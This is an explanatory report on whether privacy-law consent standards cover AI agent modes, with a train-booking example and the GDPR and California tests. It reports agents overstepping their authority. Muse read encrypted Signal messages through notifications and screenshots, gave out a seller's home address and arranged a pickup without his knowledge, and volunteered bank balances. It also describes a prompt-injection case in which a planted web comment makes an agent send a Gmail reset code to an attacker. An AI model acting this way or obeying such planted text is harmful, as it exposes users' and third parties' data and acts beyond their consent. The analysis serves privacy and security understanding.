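# Granular consent and AI agent modes: does privacy law's consent standard work for what users authorize?

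## What changes when a user turns on an agent mode?

An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan a series of steps and carry them out with tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) similarly defines an agent as a language model joined to ordinary software that can call and run outside tools. A chatbot answers a question and stops, but an agent works in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action until the task ends or something halts it. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) points out that this loop lets an agent act while the user is not looking.

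An agent mode is a setting that lets an assistant take actions as well as answer questions, or lets it act with fewer checks than before. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* explains that users of its Atlas web browser pick "Agent mode" from a menu when they want ChatGPT to click through pages for them. Some apps, such as Meta's Muse, are agents from the start, so setting them up amounts to the same choice. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that people have downloaded Muse more than 10 million times since its launch in September 2026. The choice to use an agent can take a single click. It changes what the assistant can reach and do, and how it behaves, for example how often it checks back with the user.

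### How an assistant gets access

The clearest way to give an agent access to a user's data is to connect an account. Many services do this with OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to their account at another without sharing the password. For an email account, the mail provider shows a list of the actions the assistant would be allowed to take. If the user agrees, the provider issues a token, a digital key that works only for those actions. Each item on the list is called a scope, and reading messages may be one scope and sending them another. OpenAI uses OAuth permissions for the apps that companies connect to ChatGPT, according to its *App Security Whitepaper*. Scopes differ by type of operation but seldom by subject, so a scope for reading mail usually covers both a ticket receipt and a letter from a clinic. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may also send relevant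 parts of the conversation to the app's provider, sometimes with stored memories and an approximate location, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

Scopes don't apply when an agent operates a logged-in browser. After a person signs in to a site, the site leaves a cookie in the browser, a small file that identifies the person on the next visit. An agent using that browser sends the same cookie, so the site treats the agent as the person. Unless the agent's maker has built in limits, the agent can do whatever the person can do on that site. Atlas therefore offers a logged-out mode, in which the agent starts without existing cookies. Other agents run a browser on their maker's computers. ChatGPT Work, a current OpenAI product, does this and saves the cookies but not the passwords, as MacStories reported in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*.

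Both routes can lead to the same mailbox, but under very different rules. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission setting, while its agent mode, working through a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, listed confirmation of high-impact actions among the mode's safeguards, but opening a mailbox apparently did not count as high-impact. OpenAI has since retired the agent mode.

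On a computer, a user may also give an agent access to a folder, which lets it read and change the files inside. This access can be harder to revoke than to grant. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, where old sessions kept any access they had been given. A stored payment card lets the agent spend money. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto professor quoted by Sataua, warns that an agent with access to a credit card takes in all the card's past transactions within seconds. That is true if the agent can sign in to the card account, but a card number saved for checkout lets it pay without showing it past transactions.

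An agent can also reach data in ways that do not look like access. A Meta employee reported in an internal post that Muse, on her own phone, had reminded her to answer a message from her sister. The message was in Signal, an app that encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and she had not connected Signal to Muse. Reuters reproduced the access with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. On an Android phone, Muse took the text from the phone's notifications, which it had been able to read since setup. On an Apple laptop, it combined screenshots with Apple's controls for people with disabilities. Both times it bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps.

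Meta's spokesperson called such cases isolated and said that Muse reaches other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. The employee did not recall being asked for permission, and a colleague had found notification access switched on by default. Even if users did grant access, few people who let an app see their notifications will expect it to read their encrypted messages.

### Permissions and behavior settings

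An agent's permissions cover the data it is technically able to read, the actions it can take, such as changing, sending or spending something, and the people or companies it can reach. A behavior setting changes how the agent uses those permissions without changing the permissions themselves. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that control how ChatGPT uses an app once it has access, but don't connect an account or grant anything at the provider. OpenAI still calls these settings "app permissions", so users can't rely on the label to tell the two apart. OpenAI separates the parts more clearly for its coding agent. Its developer page *权限* ("Permissions") lists a sandbox, which sets where the agent may work, an approvals policy, which determines when it must ask, and a reviewer, who answers the request.

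Users notice most how often the agent asks for approval. With an approval prompt, the user allows or refuses one action while the agent works. A standing rule allows a whole class of later actions, forbids them or requires a prompt each time. The options that OpenAI gives workplace administrators in *Admin controls security and compliance for plugins and apps* range from "Always ask" through "Any changes" and "Important actions" to "Never ask". Under "Important actions", somebody or something other than the user has to judge which actions are important.

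That judgment may fall to an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a mode like this for its browser agent. The system checks each action for safety, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and stops for user input only when needed. The user still has a safeguard but no longer sees most of the decisions.

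Other behavior settings control when an agent works and whether it waits to be asked. When OpenAI launched its agent mode in July 2025, it promised a phone notification at the end of each task (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*), which is useful only if the user is doing something else in the meantime. Users could also set a finished task to repeat every day, week or month. Some agents also act unprompted. During a routine chat about fishing weather, Muse gave a Meta employee two bank balances, though the employee had never mentioned banking to it. Reuters could not establish whether the figures were another person's or invented.

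Memory falls partly into both categories, because choosing to keep a fact is behavior, while the stored fact is data that the agent can read in later tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalog of agent products, lists memory separately from what the agent can observe and do.

A computer keyboard sale in Toronto shows how much can depend on an agent's behavior when its permissions stay the same. In September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology online, let Muse handle his listing on Facebook Marketplace. Without his knowledge, Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address, arranged a pickup and, when the buyer arrived late at night, wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

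A second seller might use the same agent, with the same account and address on file, but choose to approve every outgoing message. This seller would see the reply containing the address before it was sent, and could refuse it, or allow it and make sure to be at home. The agent would have the same access, but the likely harm would shrink from a stranger at the door to a slower sale. After twenty harmless prompts, though, the seller might approve the next one without reading it.

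Robb's case does not prove that a setting was at fault. Meta was still investigating when Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used an authorization it already had. A prompt before sending also does not control what the agent reads, and the imagined seller would not notice this limit. By the time the agent drafts the message, it has already read the address.

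### A train for Thursday

Suppose a user gives an assistant access to their mail, calendar, logged-in browser and payment card, all on one screen, by clicking a button marked "Turn on agent mode". The user then types "Book me a train for Thursday and let my friend know."

The agent opens the calendar and finds a meeting that ends at three. It searches the mail for old tickets, picks up a railcard number, and reads recent messages to work out which friend the user means. On the rail company's site, where the user has already signed in, it compares trains, chooses one, accepts the conditions of carriage and pays. Then it writes to the friend. One sentence from the user has led to a dozen or more actions. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of thirty experts in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*. They warn that each further step in such a chain makes it harder to trace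 who or what caused the outcome.

Some of this broad access is justified because the agent has to search for the message that contains the railcard number. A user who had to approve each message it opened would be better off booking the train without it. Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech whom Sataua interviewed, compares using an agent to giving someone your keys along with a to-do list. In this case, the user assigns two tasks but gives the agent access to much more than those tasks involve.

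| What the click turned on | What the train task needs | What else the click authorized |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Old tickets, the railcard number, one message to the friend | Reading every other message, including sign-in codes and letters from a doctor, bank or employer; writing to anyone in the user's name |
| Calendar | The free hours on Thursday | Reading years of appointments and the names of the people at them; moving or deleting entries; sending invitations |
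| Logged-in browser | The rail company's site | Using any other site where the user is still signed in, such as a bank, a shop or a social network; changing account settings there |
| Payment card | One fare | Paying other sellers, up to the card's limit; buying a ticket that the seller will not refund |
| Behavior | A few minutes of work, once | Choosing the train and the price; deciding what to tell the friend; carrying on while the user is away; starting later tasks; remembering what it found |

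The user probably thought about little beyond the left-hand side of this table. Even the message to the friend involves a decision about how much to disclose. "Arriving at 16:40" and "arriving at 16:40, after the hospital appointment" both carry out the instruction, and the calendar contains the information for both.

Outsiders may also try to exploit the agent's access. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text on a web page, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. OpenAI's help page for its retired agent mode described how this could happen during an errand much like the train booking. The agent checks the user's calendar and email to plan a dinner, encounters a malicious comment on a website, and follows the comment's instruction to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker. The user had authorized the agent to read the email and open the website,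 so the attacker didn't have to break into either.

Turning on the agent mode also affected how OpenAI handled the user's data. In the now-retired mode, the agent took screenshots of its browser to navigate pages. OpenAI kept these screenshots, along with the chats and browsing history, until the user deleted them, and then took up to 90 days to remove them from its systems. A limited number of staff and contractors could view this material to investigate abuse, answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the company's models. OpenAI now tells users of connected apps that disconnecting an app does not delete existing chats, saved files or memories.

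Turning on an agent mode also gives the agent access to data about people who never agreed to it, such as the friend whose messages are in the user's mailbox and the colleagues listed in the calendar. Writing about OpenAI's first agent with connected accounts, Privacy International asked in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* what happens to the data of the user's family and employer. The user may also have accepted responsibility for the agent's mistakes, such as buying a ticket for the wrong Thursday. Meta's terms of service assign users this responsibility for Muse.

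The user might later say that the agreement was about a train ticket. The company could reply that the screen offered an assistant that acts on the user's behalf, and that doing so involves all of this. Hahn and Alva (2026) warn in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work* that an aim as loose as "assist the user" can become permission for nearly anything unless technical boundaries define it. Under the European Union's data protection law, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, with adequate information and by a clear act. A company that asks for consent in writing must also keep the request distinct from other matters, such as its terms of service. Can one click on "Turn on agent mode" be valid consent to everything in the table?

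## What does privacy law mean by specific, informed and unbundled consent?

The most developed legal test for consent is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018. Article 4(11) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds duties for the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must keep written requests for consent distinct from other matters, be able to prove that it obtained consent, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. Recitals 32, 42 and 43, part of the numbered paragraphs that introduce the regulation, explain how to apply these articles. Recitals create no duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

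This wording has not changed since the EU adopted it in 2016, though the Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted it in several cases. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explains each element in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). In a plain-language summary, *Consent under GDPR* (2026), the Board treats consent as valid only if it meets all four elements of the definition.

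Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, and a company may have a different ground for much of what an agent does. If the company relies on consent, that consent has to meet every part of the legal standard.

### Freedom to refuse

A person consents freely only if they could have refused without suffering for it. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that works only if users turn on location tracking and accept advertising based on their behavior. Editing a photo requires neither, so the users' consent is invalid.

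Conditionality is the lawyers' term for making a service depend on consent to data uses that it does not need. Article 7(4) requires anyone judging whether consent is free to take "utmost account" of whether a company has done this. Under Recital 43, the presumption is that such consent is not free, and the Board expects exceptions to be very rare.

Article 7(4) does not apply to data that the service needs. An online shop needs an address to deliver a parcel, and the Board thinks the shop should rely on its contract with the customer for this instead of asking for consent. Likewise, the maker of an assistant that books trains around the user's meetings can require access to the calendar, but it could not require the user to let it train its models on that calendar, because the booking works without that.

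Refusing must not carry a penalty either. If a bank raises its fees for customers who won't let it share their payment details for marketing, the customers who agree have not consented freely. Consent is also invalid if a lifestyle app asks to read the phone's motion sensor, which it doesn't need, and then works less well once the user revokes that permission. The Board concludes that this consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data. By contrast, a retailer may stop personalizing discounts for someone who withdraws consent to the use of their shopping history, because the customer has lost only an incentive. With an agent, a lost incentive may be hard to tell from a penalty, since almost any extra data makes the agent a little more useful.

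Consent is also doubtful when one side has power over the other. The Board considers it unlikely that employees can freely refuse their employer unless refusing has no adverse consequences at all. An employer that asks staff to let an agent read their mail can therefore rarely rely on their consent.

In July 2023, the Court of Justice considered both market power and conditional access to a service in Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt (C-252/21). Facebook's terms let Meta combine users' activity on the network with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from requiring people to accept this in order to use Facebook. The Court held that a company's dominant position does not by itself rule out valid consent but is an important factor, and that the company must prove users chose freely. Users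 must be able to refuse particular data uses that the service does not need without giving up the service entirely. The company must therefore offer those who refuse, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative".

The mention of a fee raised the question of whether a platform could tell people to consent or pay. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities asked the Board, which answered in *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024). The Board concluded that, in most cases, a large online platform cannot obtain valid consent if its users may only choose between behavioral advertising and a fee. It urged platforms to consider also offering a free version without behavioral advertising, such as one with advertisements that use little or no personal data. Any fee must be low enough to leave people a real choice. In principle, an alternative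 is equivalent if it differs from the main version only as much as it must when personal data is not used for behavioral advertising.

The opinion covers only behavioral advertising on large platforms, so it applies to agent modes at most by analogy. The guidelines are more general and fit agents better. In them, the EDPB rejects the argument that people who dislike the terms can go to a competitor, because their freedom would then depend on what other companies offer. When a company lets people use its agent mode only if they consent to an unnecessary data use, the existence of a rival agent does not make that consent valid.

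### One choice for each purpose

Granular consent means a separate choice for each purpose. The EDPB gives the example of a retailer that asks customers, in a single request, for consent to email them marketing and to share their details with other companies in its group. Because the request combines two purposes, the consent is not valid for either.

The Board reads the GDPR as allowing one consent to cover several operations that serve the same purpose, while requiring a separate opt-in for each further purpose. The GDPR calls anything done with personal data "processing", including collecting, reading, storing or passing it on. Under Recital 32, consent should cover all the processing activities carried out for the same purpose. Recital 43 refers to separate consent for "different personal data processing operations" where that is appropriate, which on its own could easily be read as requiring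 a separate choice for each thing a company does with the data.

For the train booking, one choice could therefore cover opening the calendar, searching the mail for a railcard number and paying the fare. If the company also wanted to use the mail to select advertisements or improve its models, it would need separate consent for each purpose. So an approval prompt before every action gives the user more choices than granular consent requires, and perhaps not the right ones. For example, an agent could ask permission to open each of forty messages without ever asking whether its maker may train models on them.

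The number of consents a company needs then depends largely on how broadly it may describe a purpose. If it could name "helping you" as its purpose, one consent would cover almost everything. The Board rules out vague descriptions such as "improving users' experience" or "future research" unless the company adds detail. By that standard, "acting on your behalf" looks too vague, but "booking and paying for travel you ask for" is probably specific enough.

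The Board insists on a specific purpose to guard against function creep, the gradual spread of data into uses that the person did not foresee. In its example, a cable company uses subscribers' viewing habits, with their consent, to suggest films. When it later wants to let other companies target advertisements using the same habits, it has to ask for consent again because the purpose is new.

The Meta judgment suggests that purpose is not the only basis for separating consent. Meta used data from inside and outside Facebook for the same broad purpose, personalizing the service and its advertising, so a test based on purpose alone might have allowed one consent for both. The Court still considered it appropriate for users to be able to consent separately to the use of their outside data, because the processing was extensive, it significantly affected users, and they could not reasonably expect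 a social network to process data about what they did elsewhere. If users did not have that separate choice, courts should presume that their consent to the use of outside data was not free.

The source of the data can thus matter as well as the purpose. A user who turns on an agent to handle mail may be surprised that it also reads the phone's notifications, as Muse did. Even if reading both helped with correspondence, the Court's reasoning would support a separate choice about the notifications. It is still unsettled how far that reasoning extends beyond a dominant social network financed by advertising.

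### Information and a clear "yes"

A person who consents has to know what they are agreeing to. At a minimum, according to the EDPB, the company must tell them who the controller is, the purpose of each operation, what kind of data it will collect and use, and that they can withdraw consent. It must also tell them if it will use the data for significant automated decisions or send the data to a country without adequate protection. If several controllers intend to rely on the same consent, the request must name all of them.

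The company has to give this information before it starts processing the data, in language that an average person can follow. It may start with a short notice and put more detail behind a link, but it will struggle to show that people were informed if its identity or the purpose of the processing appears only in a lower layer. The Board suggests that a company could check its wording by showing the text to a panel of customers and revising it until they understand it.

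The person must then do something that clearly means "yes". The leading case is Planet49 (C-673/17), about a German company that ran an online prize draw in September 2013. To enter, people had to tick a box allowing sponsors and partners to contact them with offers. A second box, which Planet49 had already ticked, allowed an analytics service to place cookies and track their browsing for advertising. A federation of German consumer organizations sued.

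In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a box the company has ticked in advance cannot produce valid consent, because nobody can tell whether someone who left the tick in place agreed or never read the text or noticed the box. The Court also ruled that pressing the button to enter Planet49's draw did not show consent to the cookies, because agreement to one thing does not imply agreement to another. The company had to tell people how long the cookies would operate and whether third parties could access them. The Court did not decide whether Planet49 could make entry depend on accepting offers from its partners, because the German court had not asked.

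Under the EDPB's general rule, a person cannot consent through the same motion by which they accept a contract or a service's general terms. If pressing a button marked "Turn on agent mode" also accepts the terms of service, the click cannot count as consent to the use of personal data. The click can be enough if the user has already accepted the terms and pressing the button answers a clearly worded question about one use of the data. The EDPB would also accept a swipe, or turning a phone in a figure eight, provided the person knows what the gesture means. It would not accept scrolling, because people scroll for other reasons.

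The GDPR sets a higher standard, explicit consent, for special category data such as information about health or religion. The person must expressly state their agreement, for example by choosing "yes" beside a sentence that begins "I consent". The doctor's letter in the user's mailbox contains special category data, even if the agent opens it only while looking for a railcard number.

### Proof and withdrawal

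The controller has to prove that the person consented. Orange Romania (C-61/19) shows that this can be hard even when a company has a signature. The mobile phone company kept copies of its customers' identity documents. Its contracts included a clause saying that the customer knew about this and agreed to it, next to a box that sales staff ticked before the customer signed. Customers who objected had to confirm their refusal in a separate handwritten statement, although Orange would still sell them the contract. The Romanian data protection authority fined the company.

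In November 2020 the Court of Justice held that such a contract does not prove consent if the company ticked the box itself. It also doesn't prove consent if its terms could mislead customers into thinking they had to agree to get the service, or if the extra form unduly interfered with their freedom to refuse. A customer's signature shows that they accepted the document, but not that they made a choice about each clause.

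The EDPB suggests that companies prove online consent by keeping a record of the session in which the person agreed, the steps they went through and a copy of the information they saw. Showing that the website was configured correctly is not enough. The GDPR sets no expiry date for consent, but if the processing changes considerably, the old consent stops being valid and the company has to ask again. This could matter more for agents than for most services, because a software update can add abilities that did not exist when the user agreed.

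Under Article 7(3), withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The Board describes a ticket seller that collects consent to marketing with one click but accepts withdrawals only by telephone, on working days between 8am and 5pm. This breaks the rule even though the call is free. If a person gave consent in an app, they must be able to withdraw it in the same app, without paying or getting a worse service. Michael and Roesner found that users could not revoke folder access inside Claude Cowork, which would be the same kind of defect if the access rested on consent.

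After a user withdraws consent, the company must stop the processing that relied on it and delete the data, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. It may not quietly switch to another ground to carry on as before. Any processing it lawfully did before the withdrawal remains lawful. An agent's user can withdraw consent to stop the agent from reading further messages, but this does not recall an email the agent has already sent.

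### California's version

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, uses nearly the same definition. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but it must also relate to a "narrowly defined particular purpose". The Act expressly excludes acceptance of general or broad terms of use that mix descriptions of data processing with unrelated information. It also excludes hovering over, muting, pausing or closing a piece of content, and any agreement obtained through dark patterns, which are designs that steer or trap people.

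The version of the state's regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 applies these principles to screen design. The more private option must not take longer or be harder to choose than the less private one. A banner offering "Accept All" and "More Information" breaks this rule because a person can agree in one step but cannot refuse in one. A choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" also breaks it. This symmetry requirement is more concrete than anything in the text of the GDPR, although Orange Romania lends some support to a similar rule.

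The regulations also forbid businesses from bundling an expected use of data with an incompatible one. In their example, an app that shows nearby gas prices may use a person's location for that purpose, but may not make them agree at the same time to its sale to data brokers. An interface can be a dark pattern even if the business did not intend it, because the test is mainly how it affects people's ability to choose.

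California requires consent in fewer situations than the EU does. Businesses may generally use personal information as long as they give notice, and people can then opt out of certain uses, such as its sale. The strict definition of consent matters mostly when a business wants to use information in ways people wouldn't expect, or wants someone who has opted out to opt back in. An agent's maker could therefore comply with California law without asking for consent to much of what the agent reads, but where consent is required, a link to the maker's terms is not enough to obtain it.

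### The Digital Omnibus and automated signals

These rules produce many consent requests. The EDPB acknowledged in 2020 that people who face too many stop reading them, and it made controllers responsible for solving this. Marie-Charlotte Bouquet, a data protection adviser at the company ID Side, goes further in an opinion piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She argues that people use so many services that online consent as it works today is not legally valid. She proposes a tool that lets people set their preferences once and passes them on automatically.

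The European Commission proposed something similar on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The proposal kept the definition of consent and focused on how companies ask for it. A new Article 88a would have moved the rules on cookies into the GDPR from the ePrivacy Directive, an older law that already uses the GDPR's standard of consent. Article 88b would have required websites to respect automated signals from a person's browser. Large browser makers would have had to offer such signals after four years, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

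A signal like this works much like a standing rule in an agent's settings, and it raises the same difficulty of how a choice made in advance can be specific. The Board had already suggested in 2020 that people could consent through browser settings, but only if the settings separated purposes and the accompanying information named the controllers. In *Consumer concerns on Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC similarly asked governments to keep the signals and ensure they offered specific and granular choices. In September 2026 a coalition of 19 groups called for signals that bind each controller for each purpose, as Rijo (2026) reported in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*.

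California already has a working signal, the Global Privacy Control, which tells websites not to sell or share a person's information. It can apply to every company at once because it only expresses refusal, whereas consent under the GDPR has to concern a particular purpose. The same difference should hold for agents. "Never send money" is a clear rule, but "always do what you think is useful" is hardly specific consent.

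The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has rejected the Commission's approach. It dropped Article 88b from its draft in June 2026 after lobbying in which Google played a central role, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying*. Its final negotiating position, which ambassadors agreed on 21 October, also removes Article 88a (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Germany and France had opposed the signals, warning of harm to the European economy, according to Rudl's (2026) *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany still voted against the final position, as did Austria and Estonia.

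The Council would keep the cookie rules in the ePrivacy Directive and list six purposes that need no consent, including device security and anonymous audience counts. KIberblick explains that for any other purpose, websites would have to let people refuse with one click and wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. The Digital Markets Act, another EU law, already requires the largest platforms to wait a year before repeating certain requests. Member states would have 24 months to put the new cookie rules into national law.

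None of this is in force, so companies still have to work with the existing test. Negotiations on a final text can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to reach one in February 2027. That date may slip. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, describes a pause in Parliament's talks caused by divisions within its largest political group. As of December 2026, the Council has rejected the proposed Article 88b, but Parliament could still revive it.

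### A checklist for agent modes

A company that relies on consent for part of an agent mode should be able to answer "yes" to these questions. The seventh is an express rule in California, and the others come directly from the GDPR and its case law.

1. Can the user refuse data uses that the agent does not need, and still use the agent without a penalty?
2. Does the user get a separate choice for each purpose, and for data from sources they would not expect?
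3. Is each purpose narrow enough for the user to tell what it excludes?
4. Does the user learn, before agreeing, who will use which data and why, and that they can withdraw?
5. Is the request separate from the terms of service and from the click that starts the service?
6. Does the user do something that clearly means "yes", and expressly state it for special category data?
7. Is refusing as quick and easy as agreeing?
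8. Can the company show what the user saw and what they chose, and does it ask again when the processing changes considerably?
9. Can the user withdraw as easily as they agreed, and does the processing then stop?

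## When does an agent mode legally need consent, and what can one user's consent not cover?

A user who turns on an agent mode authorizes the agent to act, for example by buying a ticket or writing to a friend in the user's name. Consent under the GDPR gives a company a legal ground for using personal data. One click might do both, but the company may not need consent at all. The main alternative grounds for an agent mode are that the company needs the data to perform its contract with the user (Article 6(1)(b)) or has a legitimate interest in using the data (Article 6(1)(f)).

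The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2019* (2019), on contracts for online services, warn that users may think they are consenting when they accept terms of service, and that companies may mistake a signed contract for consent. The guidelines call accepting a contract and giving consent "entirely different concepts". Where a contract really requires the data, as with the calendar in the train booking, asking for consent would wrongly imply that the user can refuse and still get the service.

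### What the contract covers

A company can rely on its contract only for data uses that are objectively necessary to perform it. According to the EDPB, listing a use in the terms does not make it necessary, and a use can be necessary even if the terms don't mention it. If the company has a realistic and less intrusive way to deliver the same service, the use is not necessary, even if it is helpful. The contract's purpose must also be one an average user would recognize, which depends partly on how the company advertises the service. *Contractual necessity for online services* (2026), the EDPB's short version for companies, reduces the test to whether the service could technically function without the data.

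In *The EDPB's Narrow View of Contractual Necessity*, Hogan Lovells called the Board's first draft the narrowest possible interpretation. The Court of Justice has since taken much the same view, holding in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* that a data use must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative.

In the Board's example of an online shop, the contract no longer justifies using the customer's home address if the customer chooses a pick-up point. In the train booking, the search for a railcard number is the hardest case. The agent could ask the user to type the number in, which is less intrusive than searching the mail. But the provider advertises an assistant that spares users such chores, and the user expects that. A search limited to messages from the rail company therefore probably passes the test. Reading the whole mailbox in case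 something is relevant does not pass, because the narrower search is a realistic alternative.

Under the Board's guidance, when a contract bundles several services, the company must assess necessity separately for each one that the user has actively requested. This counts against a provider that might argue it has contracted to supply a general assistant, for which almost any data could turn out to be necessary. If each instruction is treated as a separate service, the instruction to book a train determines which data the agent needs. However, the Board's examples are shops, marketplaces and a hotel search engine, so a provider could contest applying the rule to each instruction an agent receives.

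Legitimate interests can cover some of what the contract does not. The company must identify an interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh it against the rights and expectations of the people concerned. It does not have to ask them first, but they can object. In its February 2026 guide *Agentic artificial intelligence*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) accepts this ground for security measures that are necessary and proportionate. It adds that an organization that replaces its travel administrator with an agent might use the same data as before. In that case it needs no new legal ground, but it does need one for any additional use.

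| Use of data in the train booking | Likely ground | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Thursday's calendar entries | Contract | The agent has to know when the user is free |
| Paying with the stored card | Contract | The user asked the agent to buy the ticket |
| Profiling past trips to guess how much the user will spend | Consent or legitimate interests | The Board rejects the contract ground for a hotel search engine that does this |
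| Keeping the railcard number for next time | Contract, if the user asked for a memory feature; otherwise consent or legitimate interests | The agent can complete this booking without keeping it |
| Checking for attacks on the agent | Legitimate interests | Security serves the provider and its users |
| Improving the provider's models | Consent or legitimate interests | The user contracted for the existing service |
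| Choosing advertisements from the user's mail | Consent | The agent can book a train without advertising |

The errand itself may therefore require no consent under Article 6. The provider could rely on the contract as its legal basis for reading the calendar, finding the railcard number and paying the fare, as long as it explained these uses beforehand.

### Where the contract is not enough

Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data, like those in the doctor's letter, unless one of its exceptions applies in addition to an Article 6 ground. Performing a contract is not one of those exceptions. If none of the others fits, the EDPB regards explicit consent as the only lawful option.

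An agent can come across such data during a harmless task. In an article for the IAPP, Keivan Navaie, a professor at Lancaster University and former adviser to the UK's data protection regulator, imagines a user who asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a doctor. The agent notices a discharge note that mentions diabetes and labels the message "endocrinology" to help it sort mail later. It also finds that the appointment clashes with a union meeting and asks a scheduling tool to negotiate a new time with the attendees. The agent has recorded a medical inference and may have revealed a union membership, which Article 9 also protects.

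A provider cannot easily avoid the problem by promising to ignore sensitive messages. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. This applies even if the company was not looking for sensitive information. A mailbox seems to be such a set, since a provider usually has to process a message to learn what it contains. A cautious provider would therefore ask for explicit consent before connecting the mailbox, even if it relied on the contract for everything else.

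Article 22 covers decisions that a company makes about a person solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The company may make such a decision only if its contract with the person requires it, the law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the decision.

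Most personal errands are unlikely to reach this threshold. Buying a train ticket creates a contract, but choosing the four o'clock train over the five o'clock is hardly comparable to refusing someone credit. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* reports that the Spanish authority recognizes a wider group of automated actions that may fall short of Article 22, the rule on automated decisions, but still carry risks. These include deleting data, entering into contracts and sending messages to third parties. Users of agent modes have most reason to worry about these actions.

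The rule on automated decisions is more likely to apply if a landlord uses an agent to reject prospective tenants. The decision affects the applicants, so any consent must come from them, not from the landlord who turned on the agent. The rule may still apply if the landlord approves each rejection. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court held in 2023 that a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. A landlord who approves whatever the agent recommends is in a similar position to that lender.

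Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive also requires a company to get consent before storing information on a user's device or accessing information already there, whether or not the information is personal. The relevant exception covers storage or access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested. If a user tells an agent to summarize a folder on their laptop, the agent can open the files under this exception. An agent that reads a phone's notifications in case they might be useful does more than the user requested, so its provider would need consent.

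Cases between these are less clear. The EDPB's 2023 guidelines on Article 5(3) explain which technologies the rule covers but do not address the exceptions. The rule also fits poorly when the agent's browser runs on the provider's computers, as with ChatGPT Work. Websites then store cookies on a device the user does not own, even though those cookies can identify the user just as well.

Agents also encounter consent requests from other companies. The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf, by mistake or because of an attack. If an agent clicks "Accept all" on the rail company's cookie banner to reach the timetable, the company will have a record of consent even though the user never saw the banner.

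### Limits that apply by default

Some of the GDPR's protections apply whatever the legal ground for processing. Article 25(2) requires a controller to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This duty covers how much data the controller collects, how far it processes the data, how long it keeps the data and who can access it. Users may choose broader settings, but the controller must not choose those settings for them in advance.

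For the train booking, suitable defaults might let the agent see Thursday's calendar and search messages from the rail company until the task ends. A company that switched on notification access during setup, as a Meta employee found Muse had done, would have to show that the agent needed notifications for a purpose the user had chosen.

An agent's memory needs similar limits. The AEPD describes a range of designs, from a single store in which the agent decides what to use, to separate stores for each activity, case and user. With a single store, a password supplied for one purpose could become available for another. Separate stores would keep the railcard number available for the next train booking without exposing it to an agent ordering groceries.

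Default protection can do more than any choice the user makes to protect a friend whose messages are in the user's mailbox, because it limits data about everyone. But like consent, it is only as strict as the company's description of the purpose.

### People who never agreed

The friend in the train booking has not accepted the provider's terms or given consent. The contract ground covers only data about a party to the contract, so it cannot cover data about the friend. The user's consent cannot cover it either, because people can consent only to the use of their own data. The same is true for colleagues in the calendar and anyone who has written to the user, as the Irish and Spanish regulators have recognized.

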